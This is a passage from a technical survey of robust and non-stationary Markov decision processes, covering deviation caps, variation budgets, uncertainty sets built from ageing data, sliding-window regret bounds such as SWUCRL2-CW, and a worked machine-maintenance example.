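Capping the number of bad steps makes the calculation easier. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) uses a nominal model that is assumed to be usually right and allows at most $D$ departures from it. The paper was a response to the same excessive caution, which arises because ordinary robust planning means preparing for everything to go wrong at once.

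In the adaptive version, nature chooses as the process unfolds, and the decision maker learns after each step whether nature deviated. The number of deviations left, $d$, becomes part of the state. At each $(s,d)$, nature either keeps to the nominal model, leaving $d$ unchanged, or picks the worst distribution in the uncertainty set, lowering $d$ by one. Once $d$ is zero, the problem is an ordinary MDP. Working backwards from the last step gives the optimal plan, and because $d$ is a whole number from 0 to $D$, the table of values is only $D+1$ times its usual size.

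In the machine example, let the nominal $q$ be 0.10 and the deviation be 0.30. The calculated value is about 5.59 with one deviation and about 4.14 with three, and in both cases nature uses its deviations immediately. But the cap counts every step away from the nominal model, so a permanent rise to 0.30 would use up three deviations in three steps. A variation budget would count that rise only once. A cap on deviations therefore suits temporary shocks such as storms but describes wear poorly.

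The same caution applies to choosing the cap. Mannor and colleagues show that if deviations occur independently, with an expected total of $\mu$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ their number is at most

$$\mu + \tfrac{1}{3}\log(1/\delta)\Bigl(1 + \sqrt{1 + 18\mu/\log(1/\delta)}\Bigr).$$

With a 2% chance of a deviation at each of 100 steps and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is about 6.6, so a cap of six is enough. Drift usually breaks the assumption of independence, because a part that is worn today will still be worn tomorrow.

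The simulation was designed to satisfy this condition. A shop ordered stock for 100 days and usually had about ten customers a day, but on random "rush" days it had 20. Over 100,000 simulated runs for each of three rush probabilities, a plan that allowed for a suitable maximum number of rushes, such as the expected number, performed about as well as the best policy based on the true rush probability. Plans that allowed for no rushes, or for one every day, did worse.

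The decision maker also has to notice each deviation. Grand-Clément stresses that this departs from the usual robust model, in which the decision maker sees only states and actions. A storm or a market crash is obvious, and an outcome that was impossible under the nominal model would reveal a deviation. But the machine can break down whether $q$ is 0.10 or 0.30, so the operator can't tell from one breakdown which value applied.

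He also describes a generalisation called $k$-rectangularity, for problems with a finite horizon. It applies when, whatever nature has done so far, its remaining options form one of at most $k$ sets. With a cap of $D$ deviations, there are at most $D+1$ such sets, one for each number of deviations remaining. The planner can then add a label for the current set to the state and use dynamic programming, but here too it must observe the probabilities nature chose. It is also unclear how to extend the idea to an infinite horizon, because the definition assumes the process visits each state at most once.

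The problem becomes much harder if nature instead chooses its deviations at the start. In this non-adaptive version, the cap limits the number of states whose parameters differ from the nominal ones. Mannor and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard when transition probabilities are uncertain, even if each state's distribution can vary only along a line segment. They can find the best randomised policy in polynomial time if only the rewards are uncertain.

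That exception no longer holds if the policy must be deterministic. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024) studied this case in *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* because randomising is often unacceptable, for example when choosing a patient's treatment. They proved that the problem is NP-hard even with two stages and a single final reward that can deviate. For that special case, they found an efficient algorithm that guarantees nearly a fifth of the best possible worst-case reward. For longer problems with more deviations, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of it unless P = NP.

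The problem is harder still when transitions are uncertain. Wu and colleagues show that, even with a budget of only two deviations, it is NP-hard to decide whether some deterministic policy guarantees more than zero. These results do not apply to the adaptive version, where tracking the number of remaining deviations keeps the problem manageable.

### Limiting total variation

Mannor and colleagues also let nature make partial deviations, each of which uses up the allowance in proportion to its size. The remaining allowance is then continuous, and they approximate it by dividing it into small units. This is close to a variation budget, except that deviations are still measured from a fixed nominal model. A variation budget measures each change from the previous kernel, so the planner must also keep track of that kernel.

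The equation that follows is derived here from the definitions, not taken from a paper. Let $P$ be the kernel at the previous step, $b$ the remaining budget, and

$$d(P,P') = \max_{s,a} \bigl\| P'(\cdot \mid s,a) - P(\cdot \mid s,a) \bigr\|_1$$

the cost of moving from $P$ to $P'$. If nature chooses after seeing the action and must stay within a closed set $\mathcal{P}$, the best guaranteed value satisfies

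$$V(s,P,b) = \max_{a}\ \min_{\substack{P' \in \mathcal{P} \\ d(P,P') \le b}}\ \sum_{s'} P'(s' \mid s,a)\,\Bigl[\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, V\bigl(s', P', b - d(P,P')\bigr) \Bigr].$$

Any change nature makes to the kernel uses up part of the budget, and the next step starts with the new kernel and the remaining budget. With bounded rewards, the right-hand side is a contraction for the same reason as in the time-constrained model, so there is only one bounded solution. When $b = 0$, the equation reduces to the ordinary Bellman equation for a fixed kernel. Drifting rewards would need a second budget, and also requiring $d(P,P') \le L$ would limit the change at each step.

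Solving this equation is impractical except in very small problems. With ten states and four actions, a kernel has 360 free entries. Even a coarse grid with ten values for each entry would produce up to $10^{360}$ combinations, before counting the levels of the budget. The minimisation is also harder than in an sa-rectangular problem, where nature needs to consider only the distribution for the current state and action. Here, because $d$ records only the largest change, nature can shift every other distribution by the same amount without using more of the budget, and some of those shifts may do harm later. A model with only one or two parameters avoids most of these difficulties. For the machine, the plan needs only $q$ and $b$.

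The decision maker must also know $P$ and $b$ at every step. If it has to infer them from the states it visits, $V$ is only an upper limit on what it can guarantee.

The table compares limits on drift for the machine, whose $q$ starts at 0.10 and has a maximum of 0.30. A change of 0.02 in $q$ is an L1 change of 0.04.

| Limit on drift | Worst sequence | Value |
|---|---|---|
| No drift | 0.10 throughout | 6.90 |
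| 0.04 per step and 0.2 in total | Rises to 0.20 over five steps | 4.83 |
| 0.04 per step | Rises to 0.30 over ten steps | 4.59 |
| 0.2 in total | Jumps to 0.20 at once | 4.17 |
| 0.4 in total | Jumps to 0.30 at once | 2.99 |
| None | 0.30 throughout | 2.99 |

A total budget of 0.4 is exactly enough for $q$ to jump from 0.10 to 0.30 at the first step and stay there, so the planner's worst case is the same as with the fixed set alone. The budget rules out many other sequences, such as repeated swings between 0.10 and 0.30, but none of them is worse than the jump.

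The same thing happens in every discounted, infinite-horizon problem with an sa-rectangular set, because a single fixed kernel, $P^*$, is as harmful as any changing one. If the budget is at least the distance from the current kernel to $P^*$, nature can move there at once and stay, so the planner can guarantee no more than the ordinary robust value. The L1 distance between two probability distributions never exceeds 2, so a budget of 2 or more never improves the guarantee for such a set.

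A total budget can still help a planner if it is too small for nature to reach $P^*$, as with the budget of 0.2 in the table, or if the set is not rectangular, so that repeated changes do harm that no fixed kernel could. In the earlier example, the process earned nothing because nature kept alternating between two kernels. Each switch uses 2 units of the budget, so a budget of 20 would allow ten switches, after which the process would start to earn rewards.

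### Is worst-case search too pessimistic?

In *Act as You Learn*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object to RATS, arguing that a planner rarely knows the current dynamics after a change and that staying cautious in parts of the environment it has since learned is wasteful. They study abrupt changes rather than continuous drift, and assume the planner knows that a change has happened but not what changed.

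Their alternative, ADA-MCTS, combines robust planning with online learning. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of actions by simulating many possible futures. A neural network learns the new dynamics and provides two measures of uncertainty, one for how little data it has about a state and action, and one for how random the environment seems to be. If either has risen by more than a set threshold since the change, the search assumes the worst possible next state will occur. Otherwise it samples the next state from the learned model. For unfamiliar states and actions, this can be more pessimistic than RATS, which shifts probability towards the worst state only as far as the rate limit allows.

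Luo and colleagues tested ADA-MCTS on two standard grid problems, Frozen Lake and Cliff Walking, and on a harder version of the bridge. The probability $p$ of moving in the intended direction started at 0.7 and then changed. Some of the other planners received the true new dynamics, while ADA-MCTS had to learn them. The results are average discounted rewards from selected settings.

| Setting | ADA-MCTS | RATS, true dynamics | Ordinary tree search, true dynamics |
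|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff Walking, $p = 0.5$ | 0.815 | 0.605 | 0.332 |
| Cliff Walking, $p = 1$ | 0.694 | 0.750 | 0.951 |
| Frozen Lake, $p = 0.9$ | 0.490 | 0.146 | 0.689 |
| Frozen Lake, $p = 1$ | 0.782 | 0.889 | 0.988 |
| Bridge, $p = 1$ | 0.183 | 0.000 | 0.729 |

ADA-MCTS scored higher than RATS with the true dynamics in 16 of the 18 settings, although some of the differences were well within the margin of error. (The paper mentions only one exception, but its table contains two, both with $p = 1$.) ADA-MCTS also took 4 to 7 seconds per decision, compared with 20 to 25 for RATS.

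RATS was most clearly too cautious on the bridge with $p = 1$, where every move succeeds. Ordinary tree search earned 0.729, while RATS earned nothing even though it had the true dynamics. With the old dynamics, RATS also earned nothing at $p = 1$ in the other two problems.

Other results are harder to attribute to pessimism. In Cliff Walking with $p = 0.5$, ADA-MCTS did far better than ordinary, non-pessimistic tree search with the true dynamics. This suggests that search quality also mattered. RATS searched only three steps ahead because deeper trees took hours per decision.

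The dynamics also stayed fixed after the change, so caution about further drift could only reduce reward. If the ice had kept getting more slippery, a planner that became less cautious in familiar areas could have been using outdated data. The thresholds in ADA-MCTS measure how well the planner has learned the dynamics it has already encountered. They set no bound on how the dynamics might change next, so the method offers no worst-case guarantee under continuing drift.

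## How should an uncertainty set be built from ageing data?

The time-constrained and tree-search planners need to know the current dynamics. An operator usually has only a record of past transitions, and under drift the older entries come from dynamics that have since changed. One answer is to centre the uncertainty set on an estimate from recent data and make it wide enough to cover both the random error in the estimate and any drift since the data were collected. Using more data reduces the random error but brings in older transitions, so the set must allow for more drift.

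### Sampling error plus drift

The derivation here comes from the definitions and a standard inequality, not from a paper. Suppose that the operator of the repairable machine ran it at full speed $n$ times in the last $W$ steps, and that a fraction $\hat q$ of those runs ended in a breakdown. If $q$ was changing, $\hat q$ estimates $\bar q$, the average of $q$ over those runs, rather than today's value $q_t$. By the triangle inequality,

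$$|\hat q - q_t| \le |\hat q - \bar q| + |\bar q - q_t| .$$

The first term on the right is the sampling error, the gap between the observed average and its expected value. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for independent, bounded observations even if their distributions differ, bounds this term by $\sqrt{\ln 40/(2n)}$ with probability at least 95%. The second term is drift. If the distribution changes by at most 0.00004 per step in L1 distance, the rate of the even rise from 0.10 to 0.30 over 10,000 steps, then the distribution behind any observation in the window differs from the current one by at most $0.00004\,W$.

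An error in $q$ counts twice in L1 distance. If the operator uses full speed on half the steps, $n = W/2$ and the radius is

$$\varepsilon(W) = 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{W}} + 0.00004\,W \approx \frac{3.84}{\sqrt{W}} + 0.00004\,W .$$

| Window $W$ | Sampling error | Drift | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.384 | 0.004 | 0.388 |
| 500 | 0.172 | 0.020 | 0.192 |
| 1,320 | 0.106 | 0.053 | 0.159 |
| 5,000 | 0.054 | 0.200 | 0.254 |
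| 10,000 | 0.038 | 0.400 | 0.438 |

The radius is smallest near $W = 1{,}320$, at about 0.16, which puts $q$ within 0.08 of the estimate. The sampling error there is twice the drift. For a general rate limit $\rho$, the best window is proportional to $\rho^{-2/3}$ and the smallest radius to $\rho^{1/3}$, so if the drift is eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long and the smallest radius doubles. Drift also prevents the radius from shrinking to zero as the machine keeps running, which it would do if the dynamics were fixed.

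The drift term is cautious because it treats every observation as though it were as old as the oldest. If the full-speed runs are spread evenly over the window, their average age is about $W/2$ and the drift term halves. The best window is then about 2,100 steps and the radius about 0.126. In another respect the formula is too generous, since its 95% applies to one state-action pair at one moment. Splitting the 5% risk of error equally among all 10,000 steps raises the smallest radius, with the cautious drift term, from 0.16 to about 0.24. (The calculation also treats $n$ as fixed, although breakdowns affect how often the operator can choose full speed.)

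This set covers the current dynamics, but a plan also depends on future dynamics. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards more than 1,000 steps away add less than 0.005 to the value, so the operator can allow for 1,000 more steps of drift by adding 0.04 to the radius. With $\hat q = 0.10$ and a radius of 0.20, the worst $q$ is 0.20. An ordinary robust policy then runs at full speed and guarantees about 83.5, compared with 80 at low speed. The operator has to move the set and replan as new data arrive.

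### When only the total is limited

Suppose instead that the operator knows only that total drift over the 10,000 steps is at most 0.4. A single jump at the next step could use up all the remaining budget, so the uncertainty set for that step must allow for a jump of that size. This derivation is also not from a paper.

The operator can't see how much of the budget has been used. Without evidence of past drift, the distance between $\bar q$ and the next value of $q$ could be the full 0.4 in L1, whatever the window, so the radius becomes $3.84/\sqrt{W} + 0.4$. The drift term no longer depends on $W$, so discarding old data only makes the set larger. Even with all 10,000 steps, the radius is about 0.44. If $\hat q$ is 0.10, $q$ could be 0.32 at the next step, and the robust choice is low speed. The rate limit allows the same total drift but lets the operator run at full speed.

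Evidence that the dynamics have already changed can shrink the set, because it shows that some of the variation budget has been used. Suppose the budget is 0.40 and the breakdown frequency was 0.10 in the first 5,000 steps and 0.25 in the next 5,000. The estimates differ by 0.30 in L1, and each has a sampling error of at most about 0.054, so at least 0.19 of the budget has been used and at most 0.21 remains. The set around the later estimate then needs a radius of about 0.26, which is the remaining budget plus the sampling error. Repeated switching between 0.10 and 0.11 would also use up the budget, but it would not show up in the estimates, so the operator would keep allowing for a jump that could no longer happen.

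### Weighting observations by age

A window gives an observation full weight until it drops out. Keehan, Anderson and Wiesemann (2026), in *Don't Look Back in Anger*, instead work out how quickly an observation's weight should fall as it ages. Their paper is about robust optimisation of single decisions, such as how much stock to order for tomorrow. The decision maker has one observation from each past period, and the distribution $k$ periods ago lies within a Wasserstein distance $\theta_k$ of the next period's. A rate limit of $\rho$ per period gives $\theta_k = k\rho$.

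The uncertainty set is a Wasserstein ball around the weighted record, in which an observation of age $k$ has weight $w_k$ and the weights sum to 1. For the ordinary Wasserstein distance, two quantities determine how large the ball must be:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_k w_k^2}, \qquad D = \sum_k w_k\,\theta_k .$$

The first is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted observations that would give the same precision. The second is the weighted average drift. For bounded outcomes, Keehan and colleagues prove that once the radius $\varepsilon$ exceeds $D$ by enough, the chance that the next distribution lies outside the ball is at most $\exp(-c\,N_{\text{eff}}(\varepsilon - D)^2)$ for some constant $c$, so the radius is again the sum of sampling error and drift.

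Under a rate limit, the best weights are proportional to $\max(0,\ \varepsilon/\rho - k)$. They fall linearly with age and reach zero at the age where drift alone could equal the whole radius. For the same radius, the best plain window is about two-thirds as long. Weighting gives only a modest gain, and the length of the memory matters much more than the shape of the weights. For the machine with evenly spread runs, triangular weights give a radius of about 0.121 with a memory of some 3,000 steps, compared with 0.126 for the best window.

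The powers of one-third and two-thirds reappear in the paper's analysis for a middle range of drift speeds. Keehan and colleagues point out that these powers match those in the regret and restart intervals that Besbes, Gur and Zeevi found for drifting cost functions. When drift is very fast, the paper's method puts all the weight on the latest observation.

They tested the method on a simulated shop with up to ten products and 1,000 customers whose preferences drifted at random. Over 3,000 simulations, weighting all observations equally did best when drift was slight. With ten products and faster drift, the weighted robust method had costs about 11% to 15% below those of exponential smoothing, in which weights shrink by a constant factor each period. The smoothing method did not plan for a worst case, so the gain came from both better weights and robustness. Because the constants in such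 bounds are usually unknown, they chose the radius and the assumed drift by their past costs, which meant the theorem's guarantee did not apply to the resulting sets.

The single-decision setting omits several features of an MDP. In that setting, each decision affects only the next period's loss, whereas an action in an MDP changes the state and so the rewards for many later steps. The theorem requires independent observations of one quantity, but an MDP has a separate distribution for every state-action pair, each with data of a different age. Most importantly, the shop sees its customers' demand whatever it orders, but the machine's operator learns about $q$ only by running at full speed.

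This last difference can keep a robust planner on a cautious policy indefinitely. Suppose $\hat q$ is 0.20 with a radius of 0.16, so that $q$ may be as high as 0.28. The robust policy is to run at low speed, which produces no new data about $q$. As the estimate ages, the upper end of the interval rises by 0.00002 per step, so the operator never returns to full speed, even if $q$ has fallen to 0.10.

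### Fitting the dynamics and the drift together

Old data can also be useful without a window or a set of weights. Ornik and Topcu (2019), in *Learning and Planning for Time-Varying MDPs Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, estimate the kernel at every past step at once. They look for the sequence of kernels that makes the observed transitions most likely, provided that the sequence never changes faster than a known limit:

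$$\max_{\tilde P_0,\dots,\tilde P_{T-1}}\ \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \log \tilde P_t(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bigl|\tilde P_{t+1}(s' \mid s,a) - \tilde P_t(s' \mid s,a)\bigr| \le \ell_t .$$

Each $\tilde P_t$ must also be a valid kernel. The limit $\ell_t$ applies to each probability separately, so the machine's L1 limit of 0.00004 corresponds to $\ell_t = 0.00002$. The limits have to come from outside the data, which is a problem in itself. Without them, the best fit would give probability 1 to every observed transition. If $\ell_t$ is always zero, the fit reduces to ordinary counting. The fitting problem is convex, so standard methods can solve it, but it grows with every step unless the agent drops old data.

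The method can adapt quickly. Suppose $\ell_t$ is 0.01 and an action that used to have other outcomes starts to have the same outcome every time. A single try at least 100 steps later makes the estimate exactly right. With 100 earlier tries on record, ordinary counting could need another 1,900 tries to come within 0.05. But the constraints also imply that if an agent has tried an action only once in the last $1/\ell$ steps, the estimate assigns probability 1 to the outcome of that try, even if it was a fluke.

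In a simulated grid, the agent's actions gradually swapped their effects over 100 steps. The average error was 0.03 for the constrained estimate and 0.11 for counting. The constrained estimate also had the smaller error when the change was twice as fast as the assumed limit (0.06 compared with 0.12) and when it came in a single jump (0.10 compared with 0.16). But counting is a weak baseline under drift, and the actions' outcomes were deterministic by the end, which favours the constrained estimate. Ornik and Topcu made a fairer comparison in a problem whose probabilities rose and fell periodically. The average error was 0.06 for the constrained estimate, 0.14 for a sliding window of about 200 steps and 0.28 for counting. They set the window's length from the drift limit rather than tuning it.

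The best fit is often not unique, and Ornik and Topcu show that the best-fitting kernels form a polytope. Using this polytope as the uncertainty set would be a mistake, because it captures only what the data leave undetermined and makes no allowance for sampling error. If the dynamics are fixed, for instance, the polytope contains only one distribution for a state-action pair after a single visit.

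Their own measure of uncertainty also includes how far one more observation could move the estimate. With fixed dynamics, this measure shrinks roughly as $1/n$ after $n$ visits, while sampling error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. After 660 visits to the machine's full-speed pair, the measure is at most about 0.002, while the 95% sampling error in the same units is about 0.075.

Ornik and Topcu use the measure to encourage exploration by adding a bonus to the reward of uncertain actions. In one test, the agent could take a safe reward or try an action whose chance of success rose and fell. Without the bonus, the agent stopped trying the uncertain action after a period of low success and did not detect its recovery, like the operator stuck at low speed. Its average reward tended towards 1. A moderate bonus raised this to about 1.15, close to the 1.2 available with full knowledge, but a very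 large bonus reduced it to 0.88.

### Acting between updates

If no data arrive, the set has to keep growing. The machine's radius of 0.16 would double after about 4,000 steps without an observation. Robots face a similar problem when they observe and replan only occasionally to save energy.

*Dynamic Regret in Time-varying MDPs with Intermittent Information* (Musavi and Ornik, 2026) studies an agent that refits the constrained estimate only at certain update times. Between two updates, the estimated probabilities can change by at most the sum of the per-step limits. The agent uses the latest estimate to plan a limited number of steps ahead, then follows the resulting policy until the next update, acting on the last state it observed. Its dynamic regret is measured against a benchmark that has access to the state at every step.

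In the bound, the main loss from skipping updates grows in proportion to the length of the gap and the rate of drift. The bound requires a mixing condition: from any two starting states, the agent's policy and the optimal one must lead to overlapping distributions of states within a fixed number of steps. The effects of past mistakes then fade instead of accumulating. But the bound takes the estimation error as given, and the theorem does not show how small the data make it.

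The bound also charges nothing for acting on an outdated state, which cannot be right. Take a problem with fixed dynamics and no exploration bonus, where the next state is one of two with equal probability whatever the agent does, and the agent earns 1 for choosing the action that matches the current state. Every term in the bound is then zero. An agent acting on an old observation matches the state only half the time, though, so it loses half a unit per step on average. (This counterexample is not from a paper.)

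*When Should a Robot Replan?* (Musavi, Puthumanaillam and colleagues, 2026) includes a separate term for errors about the state. Between updates, the agent tracks the most likely next state under its estimated dynamics. The immediate loss from drift at a skipped step is $2D$ times the change in the dynamics since the last update, plus any change in rewards. Here $D$ is the longest expected time needed to reach the most valuable state, and the change in the dynamics is measured as half the L1 distance. Further terms cover the effect of drift on later steps.

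The paper turns this bound into a rule for timing a fixed number of updates. The agent computes a score from the drift terms and the time left, and updates when the score passes a threshold or too much time has passed since the last update. In simulations of a Mars rover on slippery ground, the rule had the lowest regret in all eight reported settings.

| Drift | Regret-guided rule | Evenly spaced updates | Update when drift passes a threshold |
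|---|---|---|---|
| One late burst | 1.91 | 4.93 | 3.87 |
| Regular rise and fall | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Three short bursts | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

These simulations gave the planner the true kernels at each update and the exact limits on drift, so they tested the timing of updates but not the estimation of either quantity. In flights with a small quadrotor among dense obstacles, the rule reached the goal in 11 of 15 layouts (73%), one more than the threshold rule (67%) and three more than evenly spaced updates (53%).

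Musavi and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may do no better than even spacing if the drift limits are too loose or don't reflect when the drift occurs. A constant rate limit like the machine's would give the rule little information to use, because if rewards don't change, the score would depend only on the time since the last update and the time remaining.

### Robust learners with a moving set

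Neither of these two papers plans for the worst case. The sliding-window algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2020) doesn't either; it uses recent data for optimistic exploration. A brief search of the preprint literature found no full robust MDP learner with both a drifting uncertainty set and a regret guarantee, though a longer search might find one.

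Several papers come close. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2021) lets the kernel change at every step, but only within a set that stays the same. *ORVIT* (2025) and *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) both measure robust regret over $K$ episodes,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \Bigl[ V^{\star,\sigma}(s_1^k) - V^{\pi_k,\sigma}(s_1^k) \Bigr],$$

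where $s_1^k$ is the first state of episode $k$, $V^{\pi_k,\sigma}$ is the worst-case value of the learner's policy over a set of size $\sigma$, and $V^{\star,\sigma}$ is the best worst-case value that any policy could achieve. The learner collects its data from a single nominal environment that never changes, so the data do not age. *Non-stationary Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does assume a variation budget and studies dynamic regret, but with a risk-sensitive objective in place of an uncertainty set.

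A natural way to combine these approaches would be to let the nominal environment drift and add the sampling-plus-drift radius to $\sigma$. The learner would then face the operator's low-speed trap. To keep its regret small, it would sometimes have to run the machine at full speed to check whether $q$ had fallen, even when its worst-case plan called for low speed.

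## How do sliding-window algorithms learn under drift?

The operator who keeps the machine at low speed never learns whether full speed has become safe again. Sliding-window algorithms avoid this problem by planning for the best case instead of the worst. They estimate the dynamics from the most recent $W$ steps, consider every kernel that fits those data reasonably well, and follow the policy that would earn the most under the most favourable of these kernels. An action with little recent data could still turn out well, so the learner tries it again. These are online learning methods with guarantees on dynamic regret.

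The main example is SWUCRL2-CW (Sliding Window UCRL2 with Confidence Widening), from Cheung and colleagues. It builds on UCRL2, which Jaksch, Ortner and Auer published in 2010 for MDPs whose dynamics never change.

### SWUCRL2-CW step by step

The algorithm takes as inputs the number of states $S$, the average number of actions per state $A$, the length of the run $T$, and two settings, the window $W$ and a widening term $\eta$. It divides the run into episodes and follows one stationary policy in each. The process does not reset between episodes.

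At the start of an episode, the learner counts how often it tried each state-action pair in the previous $W$ steps. Call this count $N(s,a)$, and set it to 1 if there were no tries. From the same steps it computes the average reward $\hat r(s,a)$ and the observed frequencies of the next states, $\hat p(\cdot \mid s,a)$. It then accepts every mean reward $r$ between 0 and 1 and every next-state distribution $p$ that satisfy

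$$|r - \hat r(s,a)| \le 2\sqrt{\frac{2\log(SAT/\delta)}{N(s,a)}}, \qquad \|p - \hat p(\cdot \mid s,a)\|_1 \le 2\sqrt{\frac{2S\log(SAT/\delta)}{N(s,a)}} + \eta .$$

Apart from $\eta$, these are allowances for sampling error. With probability at least $1-\delta$, they are large enough for every pair and every step at once. They cover the distance between the estimates and the true average over the learner's visits, but not the distance between the estimates and the current values.

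The learner next runs extended value iteration, which searches over policies and models together. Starting from $u_0 = 0$ in every state, it repeats the update

$$u_{i+1}(s) = \max_a \Bigl\{ \max_{r}\, r \;+\; \max_{p}\, \sum_{s'} p(s')\, u_i(s') \Bigr\},$$

where $r$ and $p$ range over the accepted values for $(s,a)$. It stops when the values rise by almost the same amount in every state. That amount approximates the highest average reward per step that any policy could earn under any accepted model, and the learner follows the maximising actions until the episode ends.

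This is the robust Bellman equation for an sa-rectangular set, without discounting and with a maximum in place of the inner minimum. The maximum makes the learner plan for the best model in the set instead of the worst. Suppose the accepted values of $q$ run from 0.12 to 0.28. A robust planner assumes 0.28, which makes full speed worth 0.78 per step, so it chooses low speed, which is worth 0.8. An optimistic learner assumes 0.12, expects 0.89 per step and runs at full speed. If $q$ is 0.28, enough data will narrow the interval until full speed no longer looks better. As those data drop out of the window, the interval widens and the learner tests full speed again.

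An episode ends at every multiple of $W$, so the learner never follows a policy for more than $W$ steps without replanning. It also ends once the learner has visited some state-action pair as often within the episode as in the $W$ steps before the episode began. This second rule makes the learner replan when it has gained a lot of new data on a pair, but not at every step. Frequent replanning can hurt performance, because a change of policy can leave the process in a state that doesn't suit the new policy. The two rules keep the number of episodes to the order of $SAT/W$, apart from a logarithmic factor.

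The confidence regions are much wider than those in the previous section because they allow for errors at every state-action pair and time step, and because the main theorem sets $\delta$ to $1/T$. Over 10,000 steps, the machine example with 1,000 full-speed runs in the window has an L1 radius of about 0.56 before widening, compared with about 0.09 for the earlier 95% bound on a single estimate.

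### How a plain window can fail

Gajane, Ortner and Auer (2018) had already proposed a sliding-window version of UCRL2, without widening, for piecewise-stationary MDPs in *A Sliding-Window Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes with Arbitrarily Changing Rewards and Transitions*. According to Cheung and colleagues, the analysis divides the run into $K$ equal intervals. If there are at most $L$ changes, at most $L$ intervals contain one. The analysis counts one unit of regret for every step in those intervals, for a total of at most $LT/K$. The dynamics are constant in the other intervals, where the usual guarantee for UCRL2 gives a total regret of about $D_{\max} S\sqrt{ATK}$. Here $D_{\max}$ is the largest diameter at any step. The diameter is the expected time to travel between the two hardest-to-connect states under the best policy for that journey.

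Using more intervals reduces the first loss and increases the second. Setting the two equal gives the published rate,

$$L^{1/3} D_{\max}^{2/3} S^{2/3} A^{1/3} T^{2/3}.$$

This argument works well when the dynamics jump only a few times. But the even rise in $q$ has 9,999 changes in 10,000 steps, so every interval contains a change and the argument discards the whole run. To handle gradual drift, an analysis must be able to use windows in which the dynamics have changed.

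Cheung and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong in such a window, using two states with two actions each. Under the first kernel, actions $a_1$ (in state 1) and $b_1$ (in state 2) leave the state unchanged, while $a_2$ and $b_2$ move the learner to the other state. Under the second kernel, the actions swap roles. Both kernels are deterministic, and the learner can always reach the other state in one step, so the diameter is always 1.

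The kernels alternate, changing three times over a window of $W$ steps, for a total variation of 6. The learner follows one fixed policy in the first half and another in the second. With $W = 400$, the history looks like this.

| Steps | Kernel | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–101 | First, then second at step 101 | $a_1$ in state 1 | Stays 100 times, then moves |
| 102–200 | Second | $b_2$ in state 2 | Stays 99 times |
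| 201–301 | First, then second at step 301 | $b_1$ in state 2 | Stays 100 times, then moves |
| 302–400 | Second | $a_2$ in state 1 | Stays 99 times |

The learner tried each action almost entirely during periods when that action left the state unchanged. The estimate combines $a_1$'s behaviour under the first kernel with $a_2$'s under the second, so it matches no kernel that ever existed. The estimated chance of moving is 1/101 for two of the actions and zero for the others, which gives the estimated model a diameter of 101. In general, the estimated diameter is about a quarter of the window.

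The allowance for sampling error helps less as the window grows. In a run of a million steps with a window of 40,000, the learner tries each action about 10,000 times, and the formula above then caps the chance of moving at about 0.11. Every accepted kernel therefore has a diameter of at least about 9. Cheung and colleagues prove that this minimum diameter grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{W/\log W}$.

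A large diameter matters because it can make some states worth far more than others. If returning from a bad state takes about 100 steps in the optimistic model, landing there could reduce the total reward by about 100 units, and an error of 0.01 in the probability of landing there could reduce it by one unit. The regret analysis bounds this range of values by $2D$, where $D$ is the diameter of some kernel in the confidence region. If every kernel in the region has a large diameter, the bound is too weak to be useful.

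The example shows that the usual proof fails, but not that a plain window must perform badly. Cheung and colleagues fix the learner's actions in advance. They neither show that optimistic planning would choose those actions nor prove a lower bound on the resulting regret.

### What widening achieves

If the sampling errors stay within their allowances, then at the start of each episode either the current kernel lies inside the confidence region widened by $\eta$, or the dynamics have drifted by more than $\eta$ within the window. In the first case, the widened region contains a kernel with a diameter of at most $D_{\max}$, and the usual proof works.

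If the current kernel lies outside the set, then for some state-action pair, the current distribution is more than $\eta$ away from its average over the window. At least one distribution in that average must then be more than $\eta$ away from the current one. The dynamics have therefore changed by more than $\eta$ within $W$ steps, which uses more than $\eta$ of the variation budget.

The budget limits how often this can happen. Cheung and colleagues select such episodes that start more than $W$ steps apart, so each one accounts for a separate part of the drift and there can be at most $B_p/\eta$ of them. They bound the loss by 1 per step over at most $2W$ steps around each episode, for a total of at most $2B_pW/\eta$.

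In the two-state example with $\eta = 0.2$, each switch changes a distribution by 2, so the current kernel lies outside the region. Like the interval argument, the proof counts the affected steps as lost, but a small change no longer causes a whole interval to be lost.

### The regret bound term by term

For more than one state and $\delta = 1/T$, the main theorem bounds the dynamic regret by

$$\tilde O\Bigl( \frac{B_p W}{\eta} + B_r W + \frac{\sqrt{SA}\,T}{\sqrt W} + D_{\max}\Bigl[ B_p W + \frac{S\sqrt{A}\,T}{\sqrt W} + T\eta + \frac{SAT}{W} + \sqrt T \Bigr] \Bigr),$$

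where $\tilde O$ leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Term | Source of the loss |
|---|---|
| $B_pW/\eta$ | Steps written off after a large change |
| $B_rW$ and $D_{\max}B_pW$ | Outdated rewards and transitions |
| $\sqrt{SA}\,T/\sqrt W$ and $D_{\max}S\sqrt A\,T/\sqrt W$ | Sampling error in rewards and transitions |
| $D_{\max}T\eta$ | Extra optimism from widening |
| $D_{\max}SAT/W$ | Changes of policy |
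| $D_{\max}\sqrt T$ | Chance in the transitions |

The terms for outdated data grow with $W$ because each change affects the learner's estimates until the data collected before it have left the window. The data can be almost $2W$ steps old by the end of an episode, since the learner doesn't update its estimates during the episode.

A larger $\eta$ means fewer written-off steps but more unjustified optimism at every step. Cheung and colleagues set $\eta = \sqrt{B_pW/T}$, which makes $B_pW/\eta$ and $T\eta$ both equal to $\sqrt{B_pWT}$. Multiplied by $D_{\max}$, this loss increases with $W$, while the sampling error decreases. Setting the two equal gives

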